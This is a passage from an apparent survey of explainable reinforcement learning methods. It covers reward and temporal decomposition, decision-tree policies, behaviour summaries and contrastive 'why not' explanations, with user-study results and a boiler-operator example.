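That penalty can be large. If 10% of attacks are random, half the objects are friendly and hitting a friend loses 100 points, the expected penalty is 5 points per future turn. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, the penalties from all later turns would add up to 45 points in a game that never ended.

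Only eight people mentioned the odd values. All of them had seen reward bars, but they made up only about one in eight of the people who had. The other groups had almost no chance of finding the fault, because a single total would have mixed the false penalty with every other reward.

The bars were completely faithful, because they displayed the numbers the system used to choose, but they were a poor forecast of what it would do. An operator who saw −45 for friendly damage could reasonably conclude that the recommended attack would hit a friend, and override good advice. A faithful explanation can still cause this mistake, so someone also has to check whether the estimates are right.

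Showing only the differences between the actions' predicted values would make the mistake less likely. If every attack carries the same false penalty of 45 points, subtracting one attack's value from another's cancels the penalty. This would suit an operator choosing between attacks, but it would hide the fault from an engineer.

The false penalty also does not always cancel out. An attack that keeps the tank alive longer incurs more false penalties because more turns follow, so the system can undervalue survival. In a power plant, a similar error could make every action that keeps the plant running look slightly worse than it is.

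A designer could find such errors by comparing the predicted amount of each kind of reward with the amount that later arrives. If the log shows no friendly damage in a thousand turns, a large negative bar for friendly damage needs correcting. Comparing only the totals might miss the error, because an estimate that is too low for one kind of reward can offset one that is too high for another. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) similarly uses split values to help designers find out why a system is learning badly. Engineers could also re-estimate the parts with random actions switched off and give operators those figures.

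### Dividing by time instead

An action value also adds together rewards that arrive at different times. Knowing when a loss is likely can matter as much as knowing its kind. For example, if a fitter will arrive at the boiler in an hour, the operator may need to know whether the loss is likely before then.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the action value by time step. Their system predicts a list of N expected rewards, followed by one figure for everything later:

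$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\ \ldots,\ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

The symbol 𝔼 means the expected amount, given the present state, the chosen action and the policy followed afterwards. The amounts in the list add up to the ordinary action value, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values.

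In one example, a drone can fly down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, or fly up to a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

| Route | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The lists show that both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and that the drone prefers the lower one only because its coins come sooner. An operator who doesn't care about a three-step delay could ignore the preference. An operator who saw only the totals might think the lower route earns slightly more.

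The system learns the list by comparing predictions made one step apart. Its current prediction of the reward five steps ahead should match, after discounting, the prediction it makes one step later of the reward four steps ahead. Towers and colleagues retrained existing systems for three Atari video games this way. The retrained systems scored close to the originals, and training ran about 10% slower. A designer can cover a longer period without lengthening the list by grouping several steps into each entry.

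Dividing a predicted value by time step instead of by kind of reward avoids the need to invent categories. It can also show that a choice matters less than it seems. In a submarine game, the predicted reward came earlier for firing now than for waiting, but the two predictions soon converged, probably because the system would have fired a moment later anyway.

### Can people read the timeline?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested the timeline on 100 members of the public. They trained four systems to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one system's decision, and had to pick that system's goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of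 the time. Each person answered four questions with each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar past situation | 53.0% | 68% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 3.23 |

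The timeline's result depends almost entirely on one goal. People recognized the system whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and were close to chance on the other three. Only that system received negative rewards, so people only had to notice the minus signs. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a certain size and frequency.

People also gave the timeline the lowest ratings, although it came second on accuracy. They felt they understood the sentence about the next action much better, but it barely helped them. Confidence was also misleading with saliency maps. People were confident in nearly half their answers, but only 24% of those answers were right.

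The test doesn't show whether a timeline would help an operator decide whether to act now. Recognizing a hidden goal is closer to a developer's task, and people who work with a boiler every day already know what its rewards are for. But the test does show that a predicted value can be split correctly and still be hard to read.

*Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a thesis by Towers (2025), describes using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to write text beside the chart so that the timeline would be easier to understand. The sample texts read well but are not always accurate. In a brick-breaking game where an expected reward of 0.27 meant a 27% chance of breaking a brick, GPT-4o wrote that the system was likely to break one "with a high level of confidence". For a single chart from another game, it placed the same event one, two or three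 steps away, depending on which of three versions of the instructions it was given. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a program can check the number and time in a sentence against the list before anyone reads it.

Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, also explain actions over time, but through expected future outcomes. For the boiler, the explanation could show the chance of a shutdown in each of the next few hours. An operator could interpret this without knowing the size of the penalty.

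### When the splits fail

Reward decomposition fails if the kinds of reward mean nothing to the operator. Designers often add small rewards to guide learning, such as the 2-point penalty in Mehmeti and colleagues' aircraft simulation for moving away from the target. An operator who saw a bar for that penalty would learn more about how the system was trained than about the flight. Algorithms can also split the reward automatically. Lin, Yang and colleagues did this in *RD2* (2020) to help systems learn from less experience, but parts that speed up learning need not match anything an operator would recognize. Decomposition also can't be used when the only reward is for winning or losing, because there is only one kind of reward.

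Even meaningful kinds of reward can mislead if the designer divides one consequence more finely than another. If the boiler's expected shutdown loss of 10 units is split into 4 for repairs, 3 for restarting and 3 for missed deliveries, the largest bar on the screen becomes the 5 units of output lost by closing the valve. The totals and the advice are unchanged, but an operator who glances at the tallest bar will think closing the valve is the worse choice. Grouping the bars by event would avoid this, with the finer parts available on request.

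The number of bars grows with both the number of actions and the number of kinds of reward, so ten actions and 20 kinds would need 200 bars. Comparing the recommended action with one alternative reduces this to 20 differences, and Juozapaitis and colleagues' short lists reduce it further. The comparison works only if it uses the alternative the operator has in mind.

A timeline is poor at showing rewards that are rare or far away. As Towers notes, it gives separate figures only for the next N steps, so a shutdown expected after that is lumped into the last entry. When a risk is spread over many steps, the total is more useful than the separate figures, which can make the risk look harmless. For example, if the penalty for a shutdown is 100 units, a 2% hourly risk appears on a 24-hour timeline as hourly losses of 2 units or less, although they add up to 38.

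A timeline can also hide a trade-off within a single step. If an action is expected to gain 5 units of output and lose 5 through wear in the same hour, the entry for that hour is zero. Towers and colleagues suggest splitting the value by both time step and kind of reward, which would show the gain and the loss separately. For the tank game's four attacks and six kinds of reward, a 40-step timeline would then contain 960 numbers, and the designer would again have to choose the few that an operator needs.

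## Describing the whole policy by rules, text or examples

An operator who wants to know what the system will advise tonight, when prices and water levels have changed, needs a global explanation, one that describes the whole policy. Splitting the value of one decision into kinds of reward explains only that decision. The boiler with 1,000 states already has a complete global explanation, a table listing the action for each state, but it is too long for anyone to take in. A designer can replace the table with rules that cover every state but may be wrong about some, or with a few examples of the system at work, which leave people to infer what it does in most states.

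### Trees that imitate a policy

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an action. Suppose a shutdown costs 100 units, and closing the valve costs 5 units at the standard price and 12 in winter. If the system simply compares the expected losses, its whole policy fits in a tree with four endpoints, called leaves:

- Standard price: close the valve if the risk of shutdown is above 5%, otherwise wait.
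- Winter price: close the valve if the risk is above 12%, otherwise wait.

An engineer can fit such a tree to an existing policy by sampling many states, recording the action the policy takes in each, and using a standard algorithm to grow a tree that predicts the action. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, did this with 10,000 sampled positions in a maze. They kept only policies for which the tree was right in at least 99% of test positions, which was achievable because they had generated the policies from a few simple rules.

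Even 99% accuracy may be less reassuring than it sounds for a real plant. If the system makes one decision an hour and the mismatches are independent, the tree has a 21% chance of being wrong at least once in a day (1 − 0.99²⁴). The mismatches may also occur where they matter most. If emergencies make up one sampled state in 200, a tree that is wrong about every emergency can still be 99.5% accurate.

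Some mismatches between the tree and the policy hardly matter. Suppose closing the valve loses 6 units of value, and the tree's threshold for closing it is a 5% risk instead of the policy's 6%. At a risk of 5.5%, an operator following the tree would close the valve when the policy would wait, and lose half a unit. At a risk of 60%, waiting when the policy would close the valve would lose 54 units. Engineers could therefore report how much value is lost where the tree and the policy differ, as well as how often they differ.

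Size also limits decision trees, because each extra level of questions can double the number of leaves. A tree with three levels has up to eight leaves, and one with ten has up to 1,024. The boiler's tree grows with the number of prices too, because each price has its own threshold. Ten prices would require 20 leaves, although the single rule "close the valve when 100 times the risk is greater than the cost of closing it" covers them all. A tree that tests one feature at a time is a clumsy way to compare two features. An engineer can shrink the boiler's tree by merging similar prices, which adds small errors, or by adding "expected loss minus cost" as a feature, which adds no errors but gives the operator another term to learn.

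### Trees that are the policy

Imitation error disappears if the system uses the tree to choose its actions. The difficulty is training it. Neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny change to a yes-or-no threshold usually changes no decision, so the algorithm can't tell whether the adjustment helped. A differentiable decision tree replaces each hard question with a soft one:

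$$y = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\alpha(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} - b)\big)}$$

Here x is the list of features, w gives each feature a weight, b is the threshold and α sets how sharply the result y changes near the threshold. y is the share of the decision that goes down one branch. With a water level of 82, a threshold of 80 and α at 0.5, y is 0.73, and a small change in the threshold changes y slightly. With α at 5, y is above 0.999, which is almost a plain "yes".

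In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), Paleja, Chang and colleagues made each question a hard test of a single feature even during training, and used the soft version only to calculate the adjustments. They trained large trees, which learn more easily, and then removed every question whose answer earlier questions had already settled. For example, below the branch "level above 80", the question "is the level above 60?" can be removed without changing any decision.

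Their systems played a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. After pruning, the tree for the first of two kitchens had only two leaves, and the tree for the second had three. In simulated games, the trees earned average rewards of 315 in the first kitchen and 171 in the second, compared with 403 and 295 for neural networks. The networks had also trained with a more varied set of partners, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using a tree. A simple cooperative strategy that the researchers wrote by hand scored 408 in the second kitchen.

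Even these tiny trees did not make every action predictable. Each leaf held probabilities for different actions, because trees with one fixed action per leaf had not learned to play as well. An operator who read such a tree correctly could still see the system take an action they didn't expect one time in ten.

### Asking when the system takes an action

Often an operator wants to know about only one action. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a method for questions such as "When do you close the valve?" For the boiler, it would work roughly as follows:

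1. Collect the states in which the policy closes the valve.
2. Describe each state with yes-or-no statements, such as "the level is high" or "the price is standard".
3. Search for a combination of these statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covers most of the collected states.
4. Convert the combination into a sentence.

Suppose the policy closes the valve in 300 of the 1,000 states. The description "the level is high" might cover 290 of them, along with 60 states in which the system waits. "The level is high and the price is standard" might cover 270 of the 300 and five of those 60. An operator relying on the longer description would less often expect the valve to close when it doesn't, but would miss more of the states in which it does. Operators should see both error counts, because "I close the valve when the level is high" sounds like a rule without exceptions.

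The sentence can be shorter than a tree because it covers one action, but it can only use statements that someone has supplied. If nobody has written a statement about the price, the search cannot find that the price matters. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) also point out in *ASQ-IT* that the method restricts people to a fixed form of question and needs access to the system's code, and that Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on example cases but did not test it with users.

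### Tree, text or program

The same rules can appear as a diagram, a paragraph or a piece of code. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested whether the format matters. They took one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, a tree with three levels of questions, and presented it in four ways:

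- the tree itself
- a paragraph generated from the tree with a template
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four contained the same rules and described the car's policy exactly, so imitation error could not affect the comparison between formats. A person had originally specified the policy, so it was smaller and more orderly than much of what a learning algorithm produces.

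The researchers analysed data from 231 people recruited online. Each person watched the car drive for a minute, then saw four short clips and predicted its next few actions. They then answered the same questions again with one of the four explanations. For both rounds they rated their confidence, and the researchers combined the answers into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

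The letter a stands for after the explanation, and b for before it. For each question i, δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Right answers therefore add more, and wrong answers subtract more, when confidence is higher. The score runs from −8 to +8.

People with the tree correctly answered about 1.3 more of the four questions than people with the modified text (p < 0.001), and 1.1 more than people with the basic paragraph (p < 0.01). Compared with the modified text, the combined score was 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program.

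People rated the modified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001), even though they had predicted the car's behaviour less well with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people found language more usable, but the preference over the tree was fairly narrow. People rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, and trust did not differ reliably between any of the formats.

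The tree probably did better because it lets people skip what doesn't apply. They reach a single leaf by answering three questions, while someone reading a paragraph has to find the relevant sentence and check that no other sentence overrides it. People could see the explanation while making their predictions, so the experiment shows that a tree is easy to consult but doesn't test whether people remember it better.

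Among people with little computing experience, the modified text did better relative to the tree and the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer-science experience, so programmers alone are unlikely to account for the tree's overall lead.

In half of the conditions, the opening video showed the car crashing, and in the other half it showed the car reaching a finish line, though the same policy produced both. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system, but their prediction scores were no different. An operator who has just seen a system fail may therefore rate its explanation poorly because of the failure.

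### Reading a policy while working

Someone predicting a car's next move from a clip can study the tree for as long as they like, but operators usually have other things to watch. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared trees with short status phrases in the game Minecraft, where a person and a robot worked together to build a house. The tree showed every question and highlighted the current path, while the phrase gave only the contents of the leaf at the end of that path, such as what the robot was about to do.

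In their first study, 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes for questions. Neither explanation improved people's knowledge of what was happening, which they could see on the screen. Both improved their understanding of how the robot was deciding, but only the tree reliably improved their predictions of what it would do next, consistent with the motorway result.

In the second study, the researchers timed 30 people as they built the house with the robot. They classed 17 participants as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each had built the house alone. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

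Novices finished faster with status phrases than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display covered the robot's estimate of what the person was doing as well as its choice of action. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it took them more time than it saved.

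These trees had only four leaves, but the robot switched to a different one in each of five phases of the build, so people had to keep rereading. The groups were also small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the build times. Even so, the study gives a reason not to rely on prediction tests alone when choosing a display for people at work.

The preferences were also the reverse of those on the motorway. People rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, although the tree had not made anyone faster. Preference and performance can differ in either direction, so a designer can't correct for this by choosing the format people like less.

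Trees can also supply reasons for single decisions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) used a tree to explain a learning robot's decisions in a virtual team task, and report that the explanations had a positive effect. This is better evidence for drawing short messages from a tree, which also helped the Minecraft novices, than for asking people to read the whole tree during a task.

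The 2024 cooking experiment tested the effect of seeing a policy separately from the effect of being able to change it. Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each kitchen. One group studied the system's decision tree between rounds, and another played with the same system but never saw the tree. Their scores did not differ significantly. The tree had only two or three leaves, so people may have been able to work out the policy by watching.

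A third group could edit the tree between rounds by adding questions or changing actions. In the second kitchen, where players could choose whether to cooperate, this group did better than the two groups with fixed trees, and people familiar with decision trees improved more. In the first kitchen, editing brought no significant improvement, and the neural network did better than every kind of tree. A readable policy may be most valuable when the reader can act on it. Few boiler operators are allowed to rewrite the control policy, but they could use the tree to report which rule is wrong.

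### Describing only the differences

A long tree might become shorter if it left out what the operator already knows. Suppose the plant's manual tells operators to close the valve whenever the level is above 80%. A designer could describe the system's policy as "the same as the manual, except wait if closing costs more than the expected loss". Narayanan and colleagues call this a contrastive explanation of the policy, and define it as

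$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_c(s) \\ \text{same as the known policy} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here π(s) is the system's action in state s, and π_c(s) is the action of the policy the reader knows. A complete explanation gives π(s) every time. (A contrastive explanation of a single decision, which compares an action with a named alternative, is a different matter.)

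In their experiment, people first learned how a character called Alice moved through a maze: up in the half with low vertical positions, down in the other half, and nowhere if an obstacle blocked the way. They then predicted the next move of a learning system from a tree. In the contrastive trees, some leaves gave an action and others told the reader to do the same as Alice. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. Each person answered one question of each type in each of four combinations of size:

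| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Time to predict | Rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The complete trees did at least as well as the contrastive ones in every combination, and better on time or difficulty whenever they were no longer. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences. Accuracy with the contrastive tree was highest when it was the smaller of the two (92%, against 84% for the complete tree), which may reflect a benefit but could be chance.

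Forgetting Alice's rule probably doesn't explain the result, since 98% of participants answered a memory check correctly. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind may have taken effort. A leaf that refers to Alice also gives the reader a second problem to solve, and having five fewer leaves apparently didn't make up for the extra work.

The result may not hold for operators who have followed a manual for thirty years and apply it without thinking, because the participants had learned Alice's rule only minutes earlier. The study left out complete trees too large to follow, and the researchers expect contrastive explanations to do better against those. They also excluded 36 of the 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who can read a tree after a short lesson. That high failure rate is a reason to train operators before giving them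 a tree.

### Choosing moments to show

Examples can describe a policy without a tree. A behaviour summary is a set of short clips or pictures of the system in action, from which people form their own idea of its policy. There is no imitation error because the clips show what the system really did. The difficulty is choosing the clips, since a random selection from a boiler's log would show almost nothing but waiting.

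Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, devised an algorithm that selects the moments when the choice of action matters most. *I Don’t Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. The algorithm runs the system many times, records the states it passes through and scores each one:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Amir and Amir's algorithm summarizes a policy by selecting the states with the largest gaps between the best and worst action values, usually showing a few steps before and after each one. They also tested a version that skips states too similar to those already chosen, so that the summary doesn't repeat the same situation.

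The boiler shows how the rule behaves, and how it can go wrong. Suppose the operator can close the valve, wait or stop the boiler altogether, which always costs 100 units:

| Moment | Close | Wait | Stop | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal level | −5 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 5 |
| High level, 10% risk | −5 | −10 | −100 | 95 | 5 |
| Very high level, 60% risk | −5 | −60 | −100 | 95 | 55 |

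The original rule ranks the normal level first because stopping a healthy boiler would be a serious mistake, but operators don't need a clip of the system avoiding that mistake. Without the "stop" column, the gaps would be 5, 5 and 55, and the rule would correctly pick the dangerous moment. One bad action that the system never takes can therefore distort the whole ranking.

The variant in the last column compares the best action with the second-best, and it picks the very high level. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used this variant for the video game Pacman, where several of the nine controls were redundant and always had low values. The variant has the opposite weakness. If a designer added "close the valve almost fully" as a separate action, its value would nearly equal that of "close the valve", and the gap between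 the top two actions would almost disappear in the most dangerous moments.

Neither version selects close decisions, because their gaps are tiny. Clips of the system closing the valve at a 6% risk and waiting at 4% would show roughly where its threshold lies, but the summary would include neither. The rule also relies on the system's own estimates, so if the system hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, the gap will be small and the summary will omit it. The rule also can't be used on a policy that has no action values to compare.

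Amir and Amir found that people judged systems' capabilities better with these summaries than with baseline summaries, and better still with the more varied version. An operator needs this sort of judgement to decide which of two systems to rely on. Predicting a particular action is harder because it requires a rule. An operator who has watched eight clips of the valve closing at high levels may wrongly conclude that the system closes it whenever the level is above 80%. A bad surrogate can make the same mistake, but no engineer can check the operator's rule against the policy, because it exists only in the operator's head.

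### Which part of a combination helps

A clip shows what the system did but not why, so researchers have added local explanations to each selected moment. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined summaries with saliency maps. They trained three systems to play Pacman: one rewarded with the normal score, one rewarded only for eating power pills and one given a heavy penalty when ghosts caught it.

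The study had 133 participants in four groups. Two groups saw clips chosen by the varied version of HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw clips sampled at random from ordinary play. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps. All participants picked the objects that mattered most to each system, described its strategy and chose which of two systems they would want to play on their behalf.

The benefit came from the choice of clips. People who saw the selected moments were significantly better at picking the important objects than people who saw ordinary play, and were more satisfied. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown the selected moments were also significantly better at choosing the stronger system. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference on any task, though trends suggested that the maps helped people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen and compare systems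 when the clips were ordinary.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. The maps were hard to follow because they moved with the video, and one participant didn't know whether a system should look around the board or concentrate on a small area. A highlight in a photograph of a dog can simply mark the dog, but in a game people still have to work out how the highlighted object affects a plan.

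*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* replaced the maps with reward bars. Its two studies used the same four-group design, one with 127 people and a motorway simulation, the other with 159 people and Pacman. Participants had to work out each system's priorities, such as whether a car gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane.

This time most of the benefit came from the local explanation, the bars. They significantly improved people's answers in both studies, even though the groups who had them saw still pictures instead of videos. Choosing the moments well helped only in Pacman, when there were no bars. With bars, it made no significant overall difference in either study.

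The two kinds of explanation may still work better together in hard cases. One simulated driver earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were close. Participants with both explanations identified these priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars on ordinary moments, 26% for selected clips alone and 18% for ordinary clips alone. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap heavily.

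The task strongly favoured the bars because it asked which reward a system valued more, and the bars displayed the expected rewards. A test of whether people could spot a dangerous system might have favoured the clips. A boiler operator who already knows what the rewards are for would seldom need the information in the bars. As in several earlier studies, people's opinions were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped. In the motorway study, participants gave better answers with the bars but were no more satisfied or confident.

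### Letting people choose the moments

Every summary so far depends on someone else's idea of what is important. ASQ-IT, a system by Amitai and colleagues, lets users request clips instead. They fill in drop-down menus for how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, they can request clips where a car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The program translates the request into a formal logic for sequences of events. It then scans a library of recordings forward to find the end of a matching stretch, and backward from there to find its start.

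In the first study, 40 people without specialist knowledge learned to use the menus in about ten minutes, and the researchers analysed the results of 38. The participants matched requests with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Participants wanted more things to ask about, such as speed and distance, but also a simpler interface, and it is hard to provide both.

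The second study asked participants to find what triggered a fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then began trying to hit other vehicles. Eight graduate students searched for the trigger with ASQ-IT, while five looked through 40 clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected. The students with ASQ-IT did better, and used it to test and reject their own theories. The study is weak evidence about operators because it had only 13 participants, all of whom had taken a course in AI or machine learning, but operators face a similar task when they see something odd and want to know when it happens.

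A boiler operator could ask for clips of every time the level was high and the system waited. If most of the clips came from weeks when lost output was expensive, the operator would have found an exception that the 80% rule doesn't cover. But they would have to suspect an exception before they thought to ask. And if the search returned no clips, they couldn't tell whether the system never waits at a high level or the recordings don't include the conditions in which it would.

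## Answering "why not?" in ordinary language

Searching recordings for a rule takes time, and an operator often has a narrower question. The water level is high, the operator expected advice to wait, and the system recommends closing the valve. "Why not wait?" asks for a contrastive explanation of one decision, unlike the contrastive trees that compared whole policies. The two action values don't answer it. The operator could want any of these instead:

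| What the operator wants to know | Possible answer to "Why not wait?" |
|---|---|
| What closing the valve makes possible | Closing it lets the fitter clear the drain, which keeps the boiler running tonight |
| What training showed about waiting | Waiting leads towards states where shutdowns happened |
| What would have had to be different | A picture of the same panel with the drain open |
| How the advice could change from here | After ten minutes of draining, the system would recommend waiting |

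Researchers have developed a separate method for each kind of answer.

### A chain to a later action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on causal graphs by Madumal and colleagues, which show how each action affects the state and, through it, the rewards. To see what explanations from these graphs lacked, the researchers asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of a system playing the war game StarCraft II. Many of their 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

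The program answers a "why not?" question as follows:

1. Record states and actions during training, and fit a small decision tree that predicts the system's action.
2. Take the current state and push a variable just past its threshold in the tree, until the tree predicts the action the user named.
3. Keep only variables that lie on the causal path from the named action to a reward.
4. Use a neural network trained on sequences of actions to predict which later action the current one enables.
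5. Put the variable, the later action and the final goal into a sentence.

A user might ask why the system is training marines instead of building barracks. The answer is that it has fewer than 18 units, the "optimal number", and needs marines to attack, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. However, the worked example gives an actual count of 10 and an alternative of 5, and doesn't explain where the 18 comes from. Another example compares three barracks with 1.99, because the program moves a variable only 0.01 past its threshold. An operator would need to see "two or fewer" instead of 1.99.

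The tree is a surrogate for the system, so an explanation drawn from it may not reflect how the system chose its action. The tree correctly predicted 97% of actions in StarCraft II but only 68% for a simulated walking robot.

Ninety people recruited online tested the explanations in three scenarios. Each person saw every scenario and every type of explanation, in different pairings. In the first two scenarios they predicted the system's next action. In the third they worked with the system and chose their own next action. The shares of correct answers were:

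| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Causal explanation with later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Explanations that named a later action did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but they reliably did better than plain causal explanations only when people had to build together with the system. This was also the scenario most like an operator's work. Someone who knows what the system is preparing for can help with it, while knowing only the final goal leaves many possible next steps. The explanations that named a later action also included a threshold for the deciding variable, so the later action may not account for all of the improvement.

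### Records of what training rewarded

The extra models that Alabdulkarim and colleagues train alongside the policy, called influence predictors, preserve some of what action values lose about training. Each one learns about a single source of reward:

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

Here r_c is the reward just received from source c, and a′ is a possible next action. The bars around r_c remove the minus sign, so a penalty of 100 counts as 100. A high U_c therefore means a large reward or penalty is close, but doesn't show which.

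To answer "why not up?", a program simulates the route the system would take and a route that starts with the user's action. It averages the influence of each source of reward along each route, drops the influences that are about the same on both, and puts the rest into a sentence template. For example, the user might read that going down passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, while going up "feels safer". The designer has to write a label for each source of reward, and the program needs a simulator. An operator would be better off without the word "feels", which suggests an emotion and doesn't show how large the difference is.

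Influence shows that a hazard is near, but the "max" in its formula makes it a poor forecast of harm. The formula assumes that every later action is the one that brings the most of the reward or penalty being measured. Suppose the operator closes the valve now and faces the same choice once more. With a discount factor of 0.9, closing has a shutdown influence of 9, because waiting next time would carry a 10% chance of losing 100. But the system would close the valve again and run no risk.

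In the first of two experiments, 81 people predicted a system's route through a small grid. Of those who had seen influence explanations, 86% got both test predictions right, compared with 67% of those who had seen average action values, 63% of those who had seen a heat map of values and 55% of those who had seen no explanation. Only the difference between influence explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage over the other explanations.

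The second experiment used a version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers replaced the pictures of objects with unrelated ones so that the 96 participants couldn't rely on what they knew about zombies or diamonds. Predictions improved from 41% to 72% correct among people who saw influence explanations, stayed at 28% among those who saw action values, and fell slightly from 38% to 34% among those who saw neither. However, the influence explanations listed what the system would prioritize next, which came close to giving the answer because the test asked about the system's next steps.

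For this game, the researchers trained the influence predictors on the system's actual behaviour. The predictors' combined values differed from the system's own by only about 3%, but they predicted its actions correctly 73% of the time. When two actions have similar values, a small error can reverse their order. Reporting only how closely the values match could therefore make an explanation look more faithful than it is.

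### A picture of what was missing

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate a picture of what the system would have needed to see to choose the action the user asks about, which neither earlier method provides. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an action will change the surroundings. The researchers add a reverse world model, trained on the same recordings as the ordinary one but in reverse order and without the rewards. The user names an action, the ordinary model predicts what would follow it, and the reverse model works back from that prediction to the situation that should have come before.

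In their study, 70 people watched a robot in Crafter fail to make coffee. The recipes used strange ingredients such as lava, so common sense was little help, and the researchers had changed the surroundings before each attempt. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot showing what the robot's model predicted. Participants then chose which object had been changed and how, from 16 possible combinations.

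| What the researchers did | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked the way to an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People with the generated pictures also reported significantly lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, although they had twice as many pictures to look at. They took about as long per scenario, at 3.55 minutes compared with 3.68 without the generated pictures. Their workload was probably lower because looking at the extra pictures was easier than working out from the robot's movements what it was looking for.

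The experiment made the cause unusually easy to find. The researchers had deliberately trained each robot in one fixed layout, so the picture of its expected layout closely matched the scene before the tampering, and participants could spot the difference. A robot trained in hundreds of kitchens would have no particular expected place for a cow, and the reverse model could produce many different pictures.

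The reverse model also learns to reconstruct pictures, but this training does not guarantee that the policy would take the named action in the situation shown. A designer can test this by giving the policy the picture and checking whether it takes that action.

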